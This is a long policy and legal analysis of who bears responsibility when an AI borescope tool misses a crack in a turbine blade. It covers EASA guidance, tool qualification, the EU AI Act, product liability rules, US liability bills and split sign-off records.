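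In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper, which adds Level 3 and further AI techniques, and invited comments until 12 August. EASA also treats AI-based tools as a separate strand of its work for 2024 to 2027, according to *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by Waller, its representative in Southeast Asia. Rules for inspection tools could therefore come partly from that strand.

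Maintenance organisations may not have to wait for new rules to use AI. The International Federation of Airworthiness, commenting on the draft of Issue 2, expected that Level 1 AI would "surely find application in maintenance" (International Federation of Airworthiness' *EASA Artificial Intelligence concept paper (proposed Issue 2) open for consultation*). EASA expected no change to the maintenance regulations for Level 1, because a person still closes each task and signs the release. Level 2 might also fit the existing regulations, but the need for a human signature could limit what the system may do.

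Level 3 would conflict with the current rules. Today an aircraft stays on the ground after maintenance until a person declares it fit. EASA suggests that under Level 3, an aircraft would in effect stay in service until a system found something wrong and withdrew it. If the system found nothing wrong, nobody would sign for that result.

### When a tool needs qualification

The 2026 conference paper contains a more useful test for dividing duties than the levels do. The test determines whether a tool needs qualification, a formal demonstration that it is good enough to rely on. Under EASA's approach, a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If nobody verifies it this way and safety depends on it, the tool needs qualification, and higher risk should mean stricter qualification.

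In the missed-crack case, this gives the maintenance organisation two choices. It can have a person search all 80 blades independently, which requires little evidence that the tool works but saves little time. Or it can rely on the tool for blades that nobody searches, which requires good evidence that the tool finds cracks. An engineer's signature after a ten-minute check provides neither an independent search nor that evidence.

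A producer might still argue that the inspector's ordinary review counts as verification, since the inspector can look at any image. The conference paper is a statement of approach and doesn't settle that point. A rule that settled it would need to define verification by what the inspector actually examines, because an organisation can permit inspectors to look at everything without committing any resources.

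### How a tool enters a hangar today

Under existing European rules, an AI tool can be introduced into a hangar in three ways, and each requires a different party to show that the tool works.

| Route | Example | Who has to validate it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As equipment | The hangar buys software as an alternative to the viewing equipment in the manual | The maintenance organisation, to its authority's satisfaction |
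| As maintenance data | The engine manufacturer writes the tool into its manual | The manufacturer, while the organisation makes sure it uses the right version |
| As an inspection method | The hangar lets the tool view the blades instead of a person | The organisation, which must show an equal or better standard and inform the author of the instruction |

The second route is best for the engineer, because the manufacturer knows which cracks are dangerous and has the engineering data to test for them. The third may get less expert scrutiny than it appears to. Industry standards require a senior specialist to approve procedures for formal non-destructive testing, but the British regulator classes borescoping as inspection rather than testing, so a hangar might change how it reads borescope videos without consulting one.

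EASA thinks the rules on equipment already allow AI, because they let an organisation use alternatives to the specified equipment if it has verified that they are equivalent. For AI, EASA takes this to mean an equivalent ability to detect defects, which the organisation would have to demonstrate to its authority.

It is difficult to prove that a tool is equivalent to the original method when nobody has measured how well that method works. If the manual tells a trained person to look at each blade, the organisation needs to know what proportion of cracks trained people find. Without that figure, it can show that the tool found 95% of the cracks in a test, but not whether this is better or worse than before.

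For the infrared device, EASA compares training a model with calibrating an instrument. Inspectors already adjust ultrasonic equipment on a test piece with an artificial defect defined by the aircraft manufacturer. The user of an AI tool would similarly train it on a data set defined by the manufacturer, then show that it classifies all the standard samples correctly.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, if the user trains and tests the model on the same samples, the model can pass the test by memorising them. Elsewhere in Issue 2, EASA requires separate data for training and testing, and the maintenance example needs the same rule. Second, most maintenance organisations buy a tool that the producer has already trained, so they could test it but not train it.

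The number of samples also matters. Suppose the standard contains ten blades with cracks typical of real ones, and the tool must find all ten to pass. A tool that finds only 80% of cracks would still pass about 11% of the time, and a tool that finds 95% would fail 40% of the time. A test this small can catch a broken installation, but it can't reliably predict how many cracks the tool will miss over a year.

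### The American and British positions

American maintenance law has a similar result. Section 43.13 of Title 14 requires people doing maintenance to follow the manufacturer's current instructions or other methods acceptable to the FAA. If the manufacturer recommends special test equipment, the worker must use it or an equivalent that the FAA accepts. An AI tool could qualify under either provision, but the section places the duty on the person doing the work, not the tool's producer.

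The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, gives principles for future work but creates no legal duties. It distinguishes between AI that has finished learning and AI that keeps learning in use. The same distinction determined how far Matthias's argument applied to inspection tools. The roadmap also advises against personifying AI, much as Hayes and Skogstad's interviewee did.

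The United Kingdom's CAA applies the British copy of Part-145, so a British maintenance organisation has to justify alternative equipment in a similar way. In 2023 the government chose to have existing regulators apply a common set of principles to AI, including accountability and a way to contest decisions, and the CAA has built its approach on them. Those principles could support a demand for better evidence from a producer, but they don't specify how much of a borescope video an engineer should watch.

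### Whether the EU AI Act applies

The European Union's AI Act, a general law adopted in 2024, addresses human oversight much more directly. Article 14 requires the provider of a "high-risk" system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

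Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. The deployer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In the missed-crack case, this last duty would fall on the maintenance organisation, and an engineer could argue that ten minutes for verification wasn't enough support.

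Both AI Act articles apply only to high-risk systems, and an ordinary inspection tool doesn't seem to be one. Some vendors nevertheless imply that maintenance companies already need to prepare for these duties. iFactory's *EASA AI Trustworthiness Framework for Aviation* offers software that produces records aligned with "EASA Part 145 and EU AI Act obligations" and urges readers to get ready before the enforcement deadlines.

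Article 6 provides two ways for a system to become high-risk. The first applies when the AI is a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent conformity assessment. A borescope tool examines an engine but isn't a component of it. The annex's entry for the main aviation safety law is also narrow, since it refers to unmanned aircraft and their equipment. An AI system that steers an inspection drone might therefore be covered, but the software that later reads the drone's pictures of an airliner probably would not.

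Even if an AI system did qualify through that entry, Article 2(2) would exempt it from nearly all of the Act's direct duties, including those in Articles 14 and 26, because the entry is in Section B of Annex I. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes the relevant aviation rules. Article 108 adds this requirement to aviation law, and NPA 2025-07 is part of EASA's response.

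The other way a tool can be classed as high-risk is through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. The list covers safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not aircraft maintenance. It also covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers, so if a maintenance organisation used the tool's results to score its inspectors, that use could be high-risk even though the inspection itself was not.

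The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reported in July 2026 that an amendment had moved the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The duties in Articles 14 and 26 still wouldn't apply to an inspection tool that isn't high-risk.

A future aviation rule might also require a tool that someone could oversee without requiring the deployer to give that person enough authority and support. Article 108 carries over the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which include Article 14, but the deployer's duties in Article 26 are in Section 3, so aviation rules don't have to take them into account. Part-145 already covers part of that duty by requiring competent staff and a staffing plan, but EASA would have to choose to add the rest.

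### How nuclear plants qualify an inspection

Nuclear plants use a different approach, which aviation could borrow. Before an important inspection, they test whether the equipment, the procedure and the people can find the defects that matter. In the United States, an engineering code sets these tests and the NRC makes them compulsory. Many European plants follow a method developed by the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), which works roughly like this:

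1. The plant states which part needs inspection, and which types and sizes of defect the inspection must find.
2. The inspection company writes a procedure and a technical justification, which uses physics, modelling and earlier results to explain why the method should find even the most difficult of those defects.
3. The company tries the equipment and procedure on test pieces with known defects.
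4. The inspectors examine other test pieces without knowing where the defects are, or whether there are any.
5. An independent body reviews the evidence and issues certificates that apply only to the stated conditions.

ENIQ has also published advice on qualifying inspection systems that use machine learning. For borescope work, an equivalent test would use a set of videos in which some blades have cracks that neither the inspector nor the tool's producer knows about. The inspector would use the tool as in the hangar, with the same time limit. The test would measure how many cracks the inspector and the tool find together, which no producer's announcement reports.

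For such a test to show with 95% confidence that a method finds at least 95% of cracks, the organisers would need 59 cracked blades if the method misses none, or 93 if it misses one. This again assumes that the cracks are typical and that each one is a separate test. Few maintenance organisations could collect that many blades, especially since real cracks are rare and artificial ones may be easier to see. An engine manufacturer could run the test once on behalf of all the hangars that use its manual.

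Qualification doesn't guarantee a correct reading in every inspection. The analysts at Palisades were using qualified procedures when they missed the crack. A certificate could also make automation bias worse if engineers take it as proof that the tool never misses anything.

The main benefit for the engineer who signs is a smaller and more realistic job. They would no longer have to judge whether the tool was good enough, which they lack the data and time to do. Instead, they would check that the software version and camera position matched the certificate, that the inspector was qualified to use the tool, and that every blade had a usable view. Those checks could fit into ten minutes. If a crack among the accepted 5% then broke a blade, investigators could ask the people who had qualified the method why 5% was acceptable. But the engineer would still have to stop the release if the certificate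 excluded cracks at the blade root and the work order included them.

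## Proposals to hold the tool's producer accountable

A nuclear-style certificate would show who had accepted a 5% miss rate, but the producer of a borescope tool doesn't have to obtain one. The maintenance rules give the producer no duty either. Anyone who wants to hold the producer responsible for a missed crack mostly has to rely on its contract with the customer or on product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products. Legislators have proposed going further, though mostly with cars, chatbots and hacking in mind.

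### The case for the producer

The producer chose the training images and usually set the score threshold. It is also the only party that can measure the tool's errors across all its customers. At the invented rate used earlier of one miss in 250 inspections, a single engineer sees too few misses to notice a pattern. If the producer's customers did 50,000 such inspections a year, the tool would miss 200 cracks. Even if maintenance crews later found and reported only half of them, the producer could notice if many were near the blade root.

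The producer can also correct the weakness at every hangar with a software update, whereas better training for an engineer improves the inspections at only one. It could run the corrected version on saved videos of engines that are still flying and find cracks that the old version missed. It can insure against the remaining misses and spread the premium over every licence it sells.

The case for holding the producer accountable is weaker if a customer raised the threshold or moved the camera, or if customers don't report the misses they discover. It supports making the producer pay a share of the cost, often a large one, but it doesn't excuse a maintenance organisation that stopped watching the videos.

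### What producers promise and what they disclaim

On its product page, Roboflow promises that its software, which it calls "the inspection engine", will review every frame and grade findings consistently against limits. It also tells customers that their certificated inspectors "own the disposition and the airworthiness decision". GE Aerospace likewise leaves the final decision on a blade to technicians.

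But in the missed-crack case there was no finding, so there was no disposition to take responsibility for. Roboflow's wording doesn't clearly make anyone responsible for a missed crack, although the producer would presumably argue that the airworthiness decision includes it.

Contracts for inspection tools are mostly private, but terms for general-purpose AI show how a supplier may try to shift responsibility to its customers. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, reports that a major AI provider's updated commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A term like that in a borescope contract could stop the maintenance organisation recovering its losses from the producer, but it couldn't bind a passenger, who never signed the contract.

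### The European Product Liability Directive

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), expressly counts software as a product. The 1985 directive it replaces didn't mention software. A claimant doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless, but must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage they suffered.

The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave 9 December, but the EU corrected it in May 2026. Tools already on the market before then stay under the 1985 rules. A large enough update might bring an old tool under the new rules, though its producer would probably contest that.

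Under the EU Product Liability Directive, the manufacturer is whoever develops the product, has it made, or sells it under their own name. According to DataGuidance's *EU: Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal*, a recital in the Directive's explanatory introduction confirms that this includes developers of AI systems. Anyone who develops a product for their own use also counts, so a maintenance organisation that wrote its own inspection software would be its manufacturer. An organisation that bought a tool and retrained it without the producer's consent could also become its manufacturer, if the change was substantial and made the tool riskier. If the producer is outside the EU, the injured person can claim from the importer or the producer's authorised representative.

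### Whether a missed crack is a defect

Under Article 7 of the European Union's Directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court considers all the circumstances, including the instructions, the reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of the intended users. If the product's "very purpose is to prevent damage", the court must also consider any failure to fulfil that purpose.

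That last point helps a claimant in the missed-crack case because an inspection tool, much like a smoke alarm, is meant to warn of dangers it doesn't cause. The producer could otherwise argue that its software never touched the engine and that metal fatigue broke the blade. The tool's failure is still only one circumstance among several, so a single missed crack doesn't automatically make it defective.

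If the producer knew that the tool was poor at finding cracks near the blade root and left this out of the manual, the claim looks strong. The court considers the instructions, among other things, and they would have misled users about what the tool could do.

A court's decision is harder to predict if the producer had published a 5% miss rate and this crack was among the 5%. The producer would point out that the tool performed as described. The passenger could reply that they never saw the specification and were entitled to expect an inspection that found cracks. Evidence about the alternatives might decide the case. A tool that missed 5% would look fairly safe if inspectors alone missed 10%, but much less safe if a rival tool on sale at the time missed 1%. A better tool released later doesn't by itself make the older one defective.

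The producer might also say that it designed the tool as a second check and that the hangar misused it by letting it clear blades alone. But if the producer advertised that the tool would halve inspection time, a court could well find it reasonably foreseeable that inspectors would stop watching the whole video.

### Evidence, presumptions and defences

An injured passenger can't see the tool's scores or test results. Once the passenger has presented enough facts to make a claim plausible, Article 9 lets a court order the producer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and it can require the producer to present the evidence in an understandable form. The passenger would learn more from a list of scores for blade 43, with the threshold beside it, than from millions of network parameters. If the producer shows that it needs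 evidence from the passenger, it can also ask the court to order disclosure.

The European Union also lets a court presume part of the claim, and the manufacturer may then try to prove the opposite:

- The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
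- The court presumes that an established defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typical of that defect.
- The court presumes a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving them, especially because of technical complexity, and shows that they are likely.

The first presumption is of limited use here because a tool that misses a crack without any sign of error has not obviously malfunctioned, and few mandatory safety requirements apply to inspection software. A passenger would probably depend on the producer's failure to disclose evidence or on the presumption for complex cases. To show that a defect was likely, an expert could run the same software version on other videos of cracks near the blade root and count how many it missed.

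A producer can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. This "development risk" defence would be difficult to use if ordinary testing, such as repeating Tse's test with changed camera views, could reveal the weakness. Knowledge that emerges after launch also counts while the manufacturer controls the product, and the ability to supply updates is a form of control. So a producer that learned of the weakness in March and sent no update couldn't defend itself in September by arguing that nobody knew of it at launch. Failing to supply an update that was necessary for safety can itself keep the producer liable.

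### When the engineer was careless as well

Under Article 13 of the European Union's Directive, a third party's act or omission doesn't reduce what the producer owes the injured person. The certifying engineer and the maintenance organisation are third parties in a passenger's claim against the producer, so if the tool was defective and the engineer also skipped a required check, the passenger can still recover the full amount from the producer.

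Suppose a passenger loses €600,000 and a court would attribute 40% of the harm to the maintenance organisation. The passenger can collect the whole sum from the producer, which can then use national law to seek €240,000 from the organisation. If the organisation has gone bankrupt, the producer bears that loss instead of the passenger. The producer's liability can fall only if the passenger, or someone for whom the passenger is responsible, was at fault, which is very unlikely when a turbine blade fails.

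The producer can't use a contract to limit what it owes the passenger either. The contract's "solely responsible" wording may still determine how the producer and the maintenance organisation split the compensation afterwards.

### What the Directive leaves out

The European Union's Product Liability Directive covers only death, injury, property damage and data loss suffered by natural persons, and it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. An injured passenger could claim for medical costs and a ruined suitcase, but the airline couldn't use the Directive to recover the price of its engine. Nor could the maintenance organisation use it if it had to reimburse the airline. Those companies would need to claim in contract or under national negligence law.

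A person or company that takes over an injured person's rights may bring the claim under the Directive in their place. Passengers normally claim from the airline, so the main user of the Directive after a crash may be the airline's insurer, trying to recover what it has paid them.

The Directive does not affect the engineer's licence or criminal liability. Article 9 is of little direct use to an engineer under investigation, because it gives access to evidence only in a compensation case about a defective product. Passengers' lawyers could use it to obtain test results that might help an engineer on trial for manslaughter, but the engineer could not use it in the criminal trial.

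### National laws

Each EU country must write the Directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), published less than four months before the deadline, found that three of the 27 countries (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) had finished. Twelve had prepared drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven, including France and Ireland, had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Northern Ireland must also implement the Directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

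A directive binds governments, so a passenger in a country that misses the deadline would normally have to sue a private producer under the older national law. The new laws may also differ slightly between countries. Finland will continue to exclude the development risk defence, according to Reed Smith, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden have proposed easier wording for the presumption in complex cases, which may conflict with the Directive's ban on stricter national rules.

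### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 after seeing no prospect of agreement. It would have covered fault-based claims by companies as well as individuals, so it might have helped the maintenance organisation claim for losses that the Product Liability Directive leaves out.

Under the proposal, courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems. They could sometimes have presumed that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, such as when it fails to flag a crack. For systems that weren't high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove.

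According to the withdrawn law's recitals, however, it did not need to cover harm from a human assessment when the AI had only supplied information or advice. A producer would surely have pointed to the engineer's signature and argued that its tool only gave advice. The law might therefore have failed in cases where a person signs off an AI's result.

### American law and the bills in Congress

Product liability in the United States is mainly state law, and software doesn't always count as a product. McCarty (2026) notes in *New legislation would apply product liability principles to AI* that software supplied as a service has typically been less exposed to liability than products. A product liability claim could therefore depend on how the hangar bought the tool. A borescope with built-in AI is plainly a physical product, while a tool that receives the video over the internet and returns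 a result looks more like a service, even if it runs the same AI model. An injured passenger could also sue the producer for negligence, but would have to prove that the producer was careless.

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill that Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in the U.S. Congress, would treat AI systems as products nationwide. Its definition of an AI system is broad enough to cover an inspection tool. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken express promise, and strictly liable for a defective product that was unreasonably dangerous.

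This bill treats the choice of training data as part of a tool's design. To prove that a design is defective, the claimant would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. If the crack had scored just below the threshold, the passenger could propose a lower threshold as the alternative, and the producer could respond with the number of sound engines that would then have been taken off the wing.

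Under the bill, financial loss and damage to other property would also count as harm, so the maintenance organisation might recover losses that the European rules exclude. A developer couldn't use its contract to limit its liability unreasonably. The organisation, as the tool's "deployer", would be liable like a developer if it substantially modified or intentionally misused the tool. Otherwise, a court would have to dismiss the organisation from a claim under the bill on request, provided the developer was in the case and able to pay.

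The *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), also before the U.S. Congress, would instead protect the developer from civil liability for an AI system's errors, including material omissions, when a "learned professional" used the system to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish the system's training sources, performance, limitations and built-in instructions, and update this information within 30 days of discovering a serious new failure mode. The developer would lose the protection for recklessness or wilful misconduct.

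*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025) lists engineers among the professionals who would still have to verify the AI tool's output and stand behind their advice. The bill's definition of a professional may not fit a certifying mechanic, who works for a repair company and may have no client of their own.

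If the bill did apply, the engineer would learn what the tool tends to miss. But the maker of a tool that missed 40% of cracks could qualify for immunity as long as it disclosed that figure. Experiments on automation bias give little support to the bill's assumption that a well-informed professional can catch the errors.

Neither bill is close to becoming law. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* page still listed the Durbin and Hawley bill as "Introduced" in late August 2026. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), a discussion draft from Senator Blackburn would allow similar claims against developers and make unreasonable liability waivers unenforceable.

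The newer American proposals mostly address other dangers, and most would not cover a program that only marks cracks on a video. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, October 2026) described the Trump administration as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety. Representative Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose AI agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A Senate draft would give developers a duty of care, but only for the most advanced models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The AI Agent Accountability Act deals with hacking (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*), and a strict liability bill in New Jersey covers only chatbots (National Law Review, *New Jersey Bill Would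 Treat AI Chatbots as Products*).

### Stricter liability, certification and indemnity

A stricter rule could make the producer pay for any crack of a declared type and size that the tool passed, whether or not the tool was defective, provided it had a usable view of the crack. Nobody would then have to argue about whether the 5% was acceptable, because the producer would pay for that too.

Making the producer pay compensation for missed cracks would give it a good reason to find more of them, but the cheapest way to do so may be to lower the tool's detection threshold. The producer would save on compensation while airlines paid for more needless engine removals. A rule that charges only for misses would need something to balance it, such as a contractual limit on false alarms.

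Certification with continuing duties would hold the maker accountable before an accident as well as after one. Besides passing a test, the maker would have to collect reports of missed cracks, warn every customer about any pattern in them, and test each new version before it went into use. The authority could suspend the certificate if the maker failed in these duties. If the duties were mandatory safety requirements, breaching one could also lead a European court to presume the tool was defective.

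A contractual indemnity is a promise by the producer to reimburse the maintenance organisation. It requires no new law, and it can cover the commercial losses that the Product Liability Directive leaves out. Its value depends on the limits in the contract. If the airline claims €8 million for a ruined engine and the contract caps the producer's liability at one year's fees of €60,000, the organisation or its insurer would still have to pay €7.94 million. A large airline group may be able to negotiate a higher cap, while a small workshop will probably have to accept the standard terms.

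### Immunity for the user: the Automated Vehicles Act

The United Kingdom's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* goes further for self-driving cars, giving the "user-in-charge" immunity from offences that arise from the way the vehicle drives. The user-in-charge is the person who is in the vehicle and able to take control, but isn't controlling it while an authorised self-driving feature is on. The sections on this immunity were not yet in force in August 2024.

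Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the company that puts a vehicle forward for authorisation takes over part of the responsibility. It is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test, according to Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*. Taylor Wessing's *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act* explains that the government can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the company doesn't meet the conditions or the vehicle commits a traffic infraction.

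The immunity covers only criminal liability. Insurers pay civil claims from other road users under a 2018 Act, according to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, and the government may also order the company to provide redress for some breaches.

The main parts of the Act could be adapted for inspection roughly as follows. The details on authorisation and the safety standard come from 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

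| In a car | Possible equivalent in a hangar |
| --- | --- |
| The authorisation specifies the feature and the places and circumstances for its use | The certificate specifies the software version, engine type, blade stage and camera position |
| The vehicle must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver | The tool must find at least as many cracks as a careful and competent inspector |
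| The user has immunity for the way the vehicle drives | The inspector and engineer have immunity for a crack that the tool passed |
| Immunity ends if the vehicle demands a takeover and the time allowed runs out | Immunity ends if the tool reports no usable view and nobody takes another picture |
| Immunity doesn't apply if the user deliberately interfered with the equipment to use the feature outside its limits | Immunity doesn't apply if someone deliberately bypassed the tool's limits |
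| The user still answers for their own condition and for careless driving after taking control | The inspector still answers for fitness to work and for blades they inspect themselves |

The Act also protects a user who couldn't reasonably have known that the authorisation had ended. An engineer would need the same protection if an authority suspended the tool's certificate an hour before the inspection.

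This model fits the missed-crack case better than it may seem. Passengers can already get compensation from the airline, while the engineer's most serious risk is criminal liability, which the Act shifts. An aviation version would also have to cover action against the engineer's licence, since losing it can end a career even without a prosecution.

This proposal fits only automatic clearance. An inspector who watches video on which the tool has drawn boxes is still searching and should answer for that search, just as a driver using cruise control answers for the driving. Maintenance law would also have to change, because European engineers must currently verify the work before they sign. Under the proposal, they could instead verify that hangar staff had used the tool within the terms of its certificate.

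To set the standard, the authority would also need to know what share of cracks a careful inspector finds, a figure that hangars also lack when they try to prove equivalence. Until someone measures it, an authority could give engineers immunity for relying on a tool that performs worse than they do.

### What would change in the missed-crack case

The table assumes that the engineer followed the approved procedure and that the blade injured a passenger and ruined the engine.

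| Rule | Passenger's claim against the producer | The companies' own losses | Certifying engineer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Succeeds if the tool was defective | Not covered | Licence and criminal exposure unchanged |
| Present American law | Depends on the state, and may be harder if the tool is a service | Mostly a matter of contract | Unchanged |
| AI LEAD Act | Succeeds for a defect, careless design, missing warning or broken promise | Could be covered | May be dismissed from a claim under the bill, but not from other proceedings |
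| RISE Act, if it covers the engineer | Fails if the producer disclosed the limits and wasn't reckless | Probably fails too | The most obvious person left to sue, apart from their employer |
| Strict liability for every miss | Succeeds without proof of a defect | Depends on how the law is written | Unchanged |
| Certification with continuing duties | Easier if the producer broke a duty | Easier if the contract refers to the duties | Can rely on the certificate when explaining the release |
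| Indemnity from the producer | Unchanged | Covered up to the cap | Unchanged, unless it includes legal defence costs |
| Immunity for the user | Needs a separate rule on compensation | Needs a separate rule | Protected for the tool's miss, but not for their own checks |

Most of these rules move money between companies and insurers without changing the engineer's position. For someone concerned mainly with the engineer, certification and immunity are therefore better starting points than strict liability.

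### Misuse and careless signing

Producers object that they can't control how their software is used in a hangar. This is fair when an organisation deliberately uses the software on an engine it wasn't trained on, and the AI LEAD Act would make that organisation liable like a developer. But producers can prevent or detect some misuse. The software could reject footage of an unfamiliar engine type, warn that the camera angle has changed, or record that nobody opened the video. If a producer can detect that half its customers use the software as their only check when it was meant to be a second one, that misuse is foreseeable and the producer should act to address it.

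Another worry is that engineers will sign carelessly if the producer pays for missed cracks. In the invented figures, if an engineer who had been skimming stopped checking altogether, misses would rise only from four cracks in 100 to five. The producer would offset that rise if having to pay for misses led it to cut the tool's miss rate from 5% to 4%. With engineers as alert as the BAM trainees, the tool and engineer together missed only 2.9 cracks in 100, so the producer would have to improve the tool much more to make up for engineers who stopped checking.

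In the hiring experiment, reminding people of their responsibility seemed to make them check little more, so relieving engineers of some responsibility may not make them check much less. This is a guess, because nobody has tested immunity with aircraft maintenance engineers. It would still be sensible to keep the engineer liable for checks that a person can do in ten minutes, such as confirming the software version and the list of usable views.

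### Higher prices and small producers

A producer that has to pay for missed cracks will charge more for its tool. The tool passes a cracked blade once in 250 inspections. Suppose one in 500 of those blades then breaks and causes €50 million of losses. In the rest, someone else finds the crack in time or it never grows. The expected loss would be €400 per inspection. If one in 50 broke, it would be €4,000, and an airline might decide the tool was no longer worth buying.

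Airlines, workshops and their insurers already pay much of this cost. If the producer took it over, premiums for airlines and workshops should fall as the price of the tool rose. The total could still go up, since producers would need new insurance and legal disputes would involve another defendant. Insurers might also charge a new producer high premiums until it could show them reliable miss rates.

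Withdrawing a good tool would be worse than raising its price, because in the invented figures even an engineer who skimmed missed fewer cracks with the tool than a careful engineer did without it. Immunity for producers, like that in the RISE Act, would keep more tools on the market, but it would protect bad tools as much as good ones. Limiting immunity to tools that had passed an independent test would serve passengers better.

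A small producer with 20 employees can't pay for an air crash, however much it legally owes. The European Union lets member states set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent manufacturers, but doesn't require them to. It also lets a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product agree not to recover compensation from that company. A borescope maker could therefore buy a start-up's network, sell it inside its own instrument, and carry the liability to injured people. Under the AI LEAD Act, the maintenance organisation, as deployer, would be liable in place of an insolvent developer. This would protect the victim but make the organisation pay for choosing a financially weak supplier.

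An authority could also require adequate insurance before certifying a tool for automatic clearance. This would prevent some start-ups from offering automatic clearance, but they could still sell software that draws boxes on a video while an inspector watches every blade.

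## Ways to share and record responsibility

Certificates, insurance and immunity all depend on knowing who checked what, but in the missed-crack case neither the work card nor the release shows whether anyone looked at the blade that broke. Each party could instead sign only for what it can know, and the parties could keep a record that lets others check those assurances later.

### Four statements behind one signature

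European practice already divides the work to some extent, since the inspector signs for the task and the engineer for the release. A split sign-off would add the producer and the maintenance organisation. The maintenance rules don't require this, and the wording below is invented.

| Who signs | What they could state | What would make it false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Producer | Version 4.2, with a score threshold of 0.50, found 380 of 400 cracks longer than 2 mm in our test. We did not test it on cracks at the blade root. | The test used another version, or the producer left out a worse result |
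| Maintenance organisation | We compared the tool with our own inspectors on this engine type. We use the version, threshold and camera position that we tested. | Nobody made the comparison, or someone has changed a setting since |
| Inspector | The images give a usable view of all 80 blades from tip to root. I searched the roots myself and found no crack. | Soot hid one of the roots, or the inspector did not search them |
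| Certifying engineer | I release the engine because nobody found a crack outside limits. I relied on the tool for the rest of each blade and on the inspector for the roots. | The engineer never asked whether anyone had searched the roots |

The main benefit comes before the release. If the producer must record that it never tested the tool on blade roots, the organisation can see that a person must search them. With only a single signature at the end, that gap could go unnoticed until a blade broke.

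If the tool or the inspector has recorded a finding, the engineer also states what was decided about it and why, for example "blade 12, accepted, mark was soot and came off with cleaning". If there is no finding, as in the missed-crack case, the engineer has to explain why that result is believable. This is harder than repeating the result, but more useful.

The four statements would support the release certificate but couldn't replace it, because European law still requires certifying staff to verify the work. As part of that verification, the engineer would check that the statements are consistent with each other and match the engine in the hangar.

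### Accepting a result or judging with advice

An inspector's statement must also show how the inspector used the tool. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, distinguishes two arrangements that can look identical on a work card. In adjudication, the AI produces the result and an authorised person accepts it, perhaps after revising it. In assistance, the person produces the result, and the AI's output stays in the file only as labelled advice.

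Both require a record of who the person was, what authority they had, what the AI contributed, which evidence they consulted and why they decided as they did. The difference lies in the act that they record:

- Under adjudication, the inspector records an acceptance: "I accept the tool's result for blades 1 to 80, after checking the images of ten."
- Under assistance, the inspector records their own judgement: "I viewed blades 1 to 80 and found no crack. The tool marked blade 12, which I judged to be soot."

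The inspector in the missed-crack case accepted the tool's result but signed the card as if they had viewed every blade. Under Tan's framework, the card would have shown the difference. The framework also keeps the existing process running without AI until the required evidence and authority for the task are in place.

*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) distinguishes systems whose output people can override from systems that can't proceed until a person has made a judgement. An aircraft can't return to service until an engineer signs, so the release itself appears to be the second kind. But nothing stopped the work card from going forward when nobody had judged blade 43.

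Tan tried the framework on the structural analysis of a wing spar, a beam that runs along a wing, and divided the work into 17 units. In one check, the calculated stress was 246.5 megapascals, well below the material's limit of 469. But the figure had risen by about 26% when the computer model became more detailed, and the rules fixed in advance allowed only 5%. The software therefore did not give a pass and referred the question to an engineer. Similarly, an inspection tool that had no usable view of a blade root could report "not inspected" instead of counting the blade as clear.

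This was a single study that didn't involve a maintenance inspection, and Tan also made the engineering judgements in it. The framework ensures that an authorised person makes a traceable decision, but not that the decision is right. Tan describes it as an account of governance, "not a theory of legal liability".

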